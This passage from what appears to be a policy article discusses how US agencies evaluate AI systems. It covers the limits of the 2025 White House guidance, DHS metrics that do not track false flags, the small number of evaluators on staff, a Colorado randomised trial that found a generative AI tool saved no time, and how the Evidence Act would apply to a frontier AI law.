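- White House guidance from 2025 requires testing before use, impact assessments and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI.

Agencies have made little use of this authority. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. According to a business case, the department's system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo beat every performance target, but none of the targets covered how often it flagged innocent people.

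A shortage of money and staff is part of the problem. A federal commission had recommended letting agencies spend a small share of their programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left that out of the Evidence Act. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. A later administration can also withdraw the White House guidance without a vote in Congress.

Colorado's labour department did run a proper trial, and the result was useful. It worked with Stanford researchers and the US Department of Labor to test a generative AI tool that helped staff gather facts for unemployment claims. The randomised comparison found no time savings, which were the benefit the researchers had expected. A staff survey or a before-and-after comparison would have made the tool look like a success, because staff liked it and the work went better than in the past.

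These laws cover agencies' own programmes and purchases, so they don't make a private developer test whether its safety framework works. If Congress passed a law on frontier AI, the Evidence Act would largely let the agency enforcing it decide whether to include that law in its evaluation plan. Congress could remove that discretion by requiring the evaluation in the AI law itself, along with a budget, a deadline and access to developers' records.
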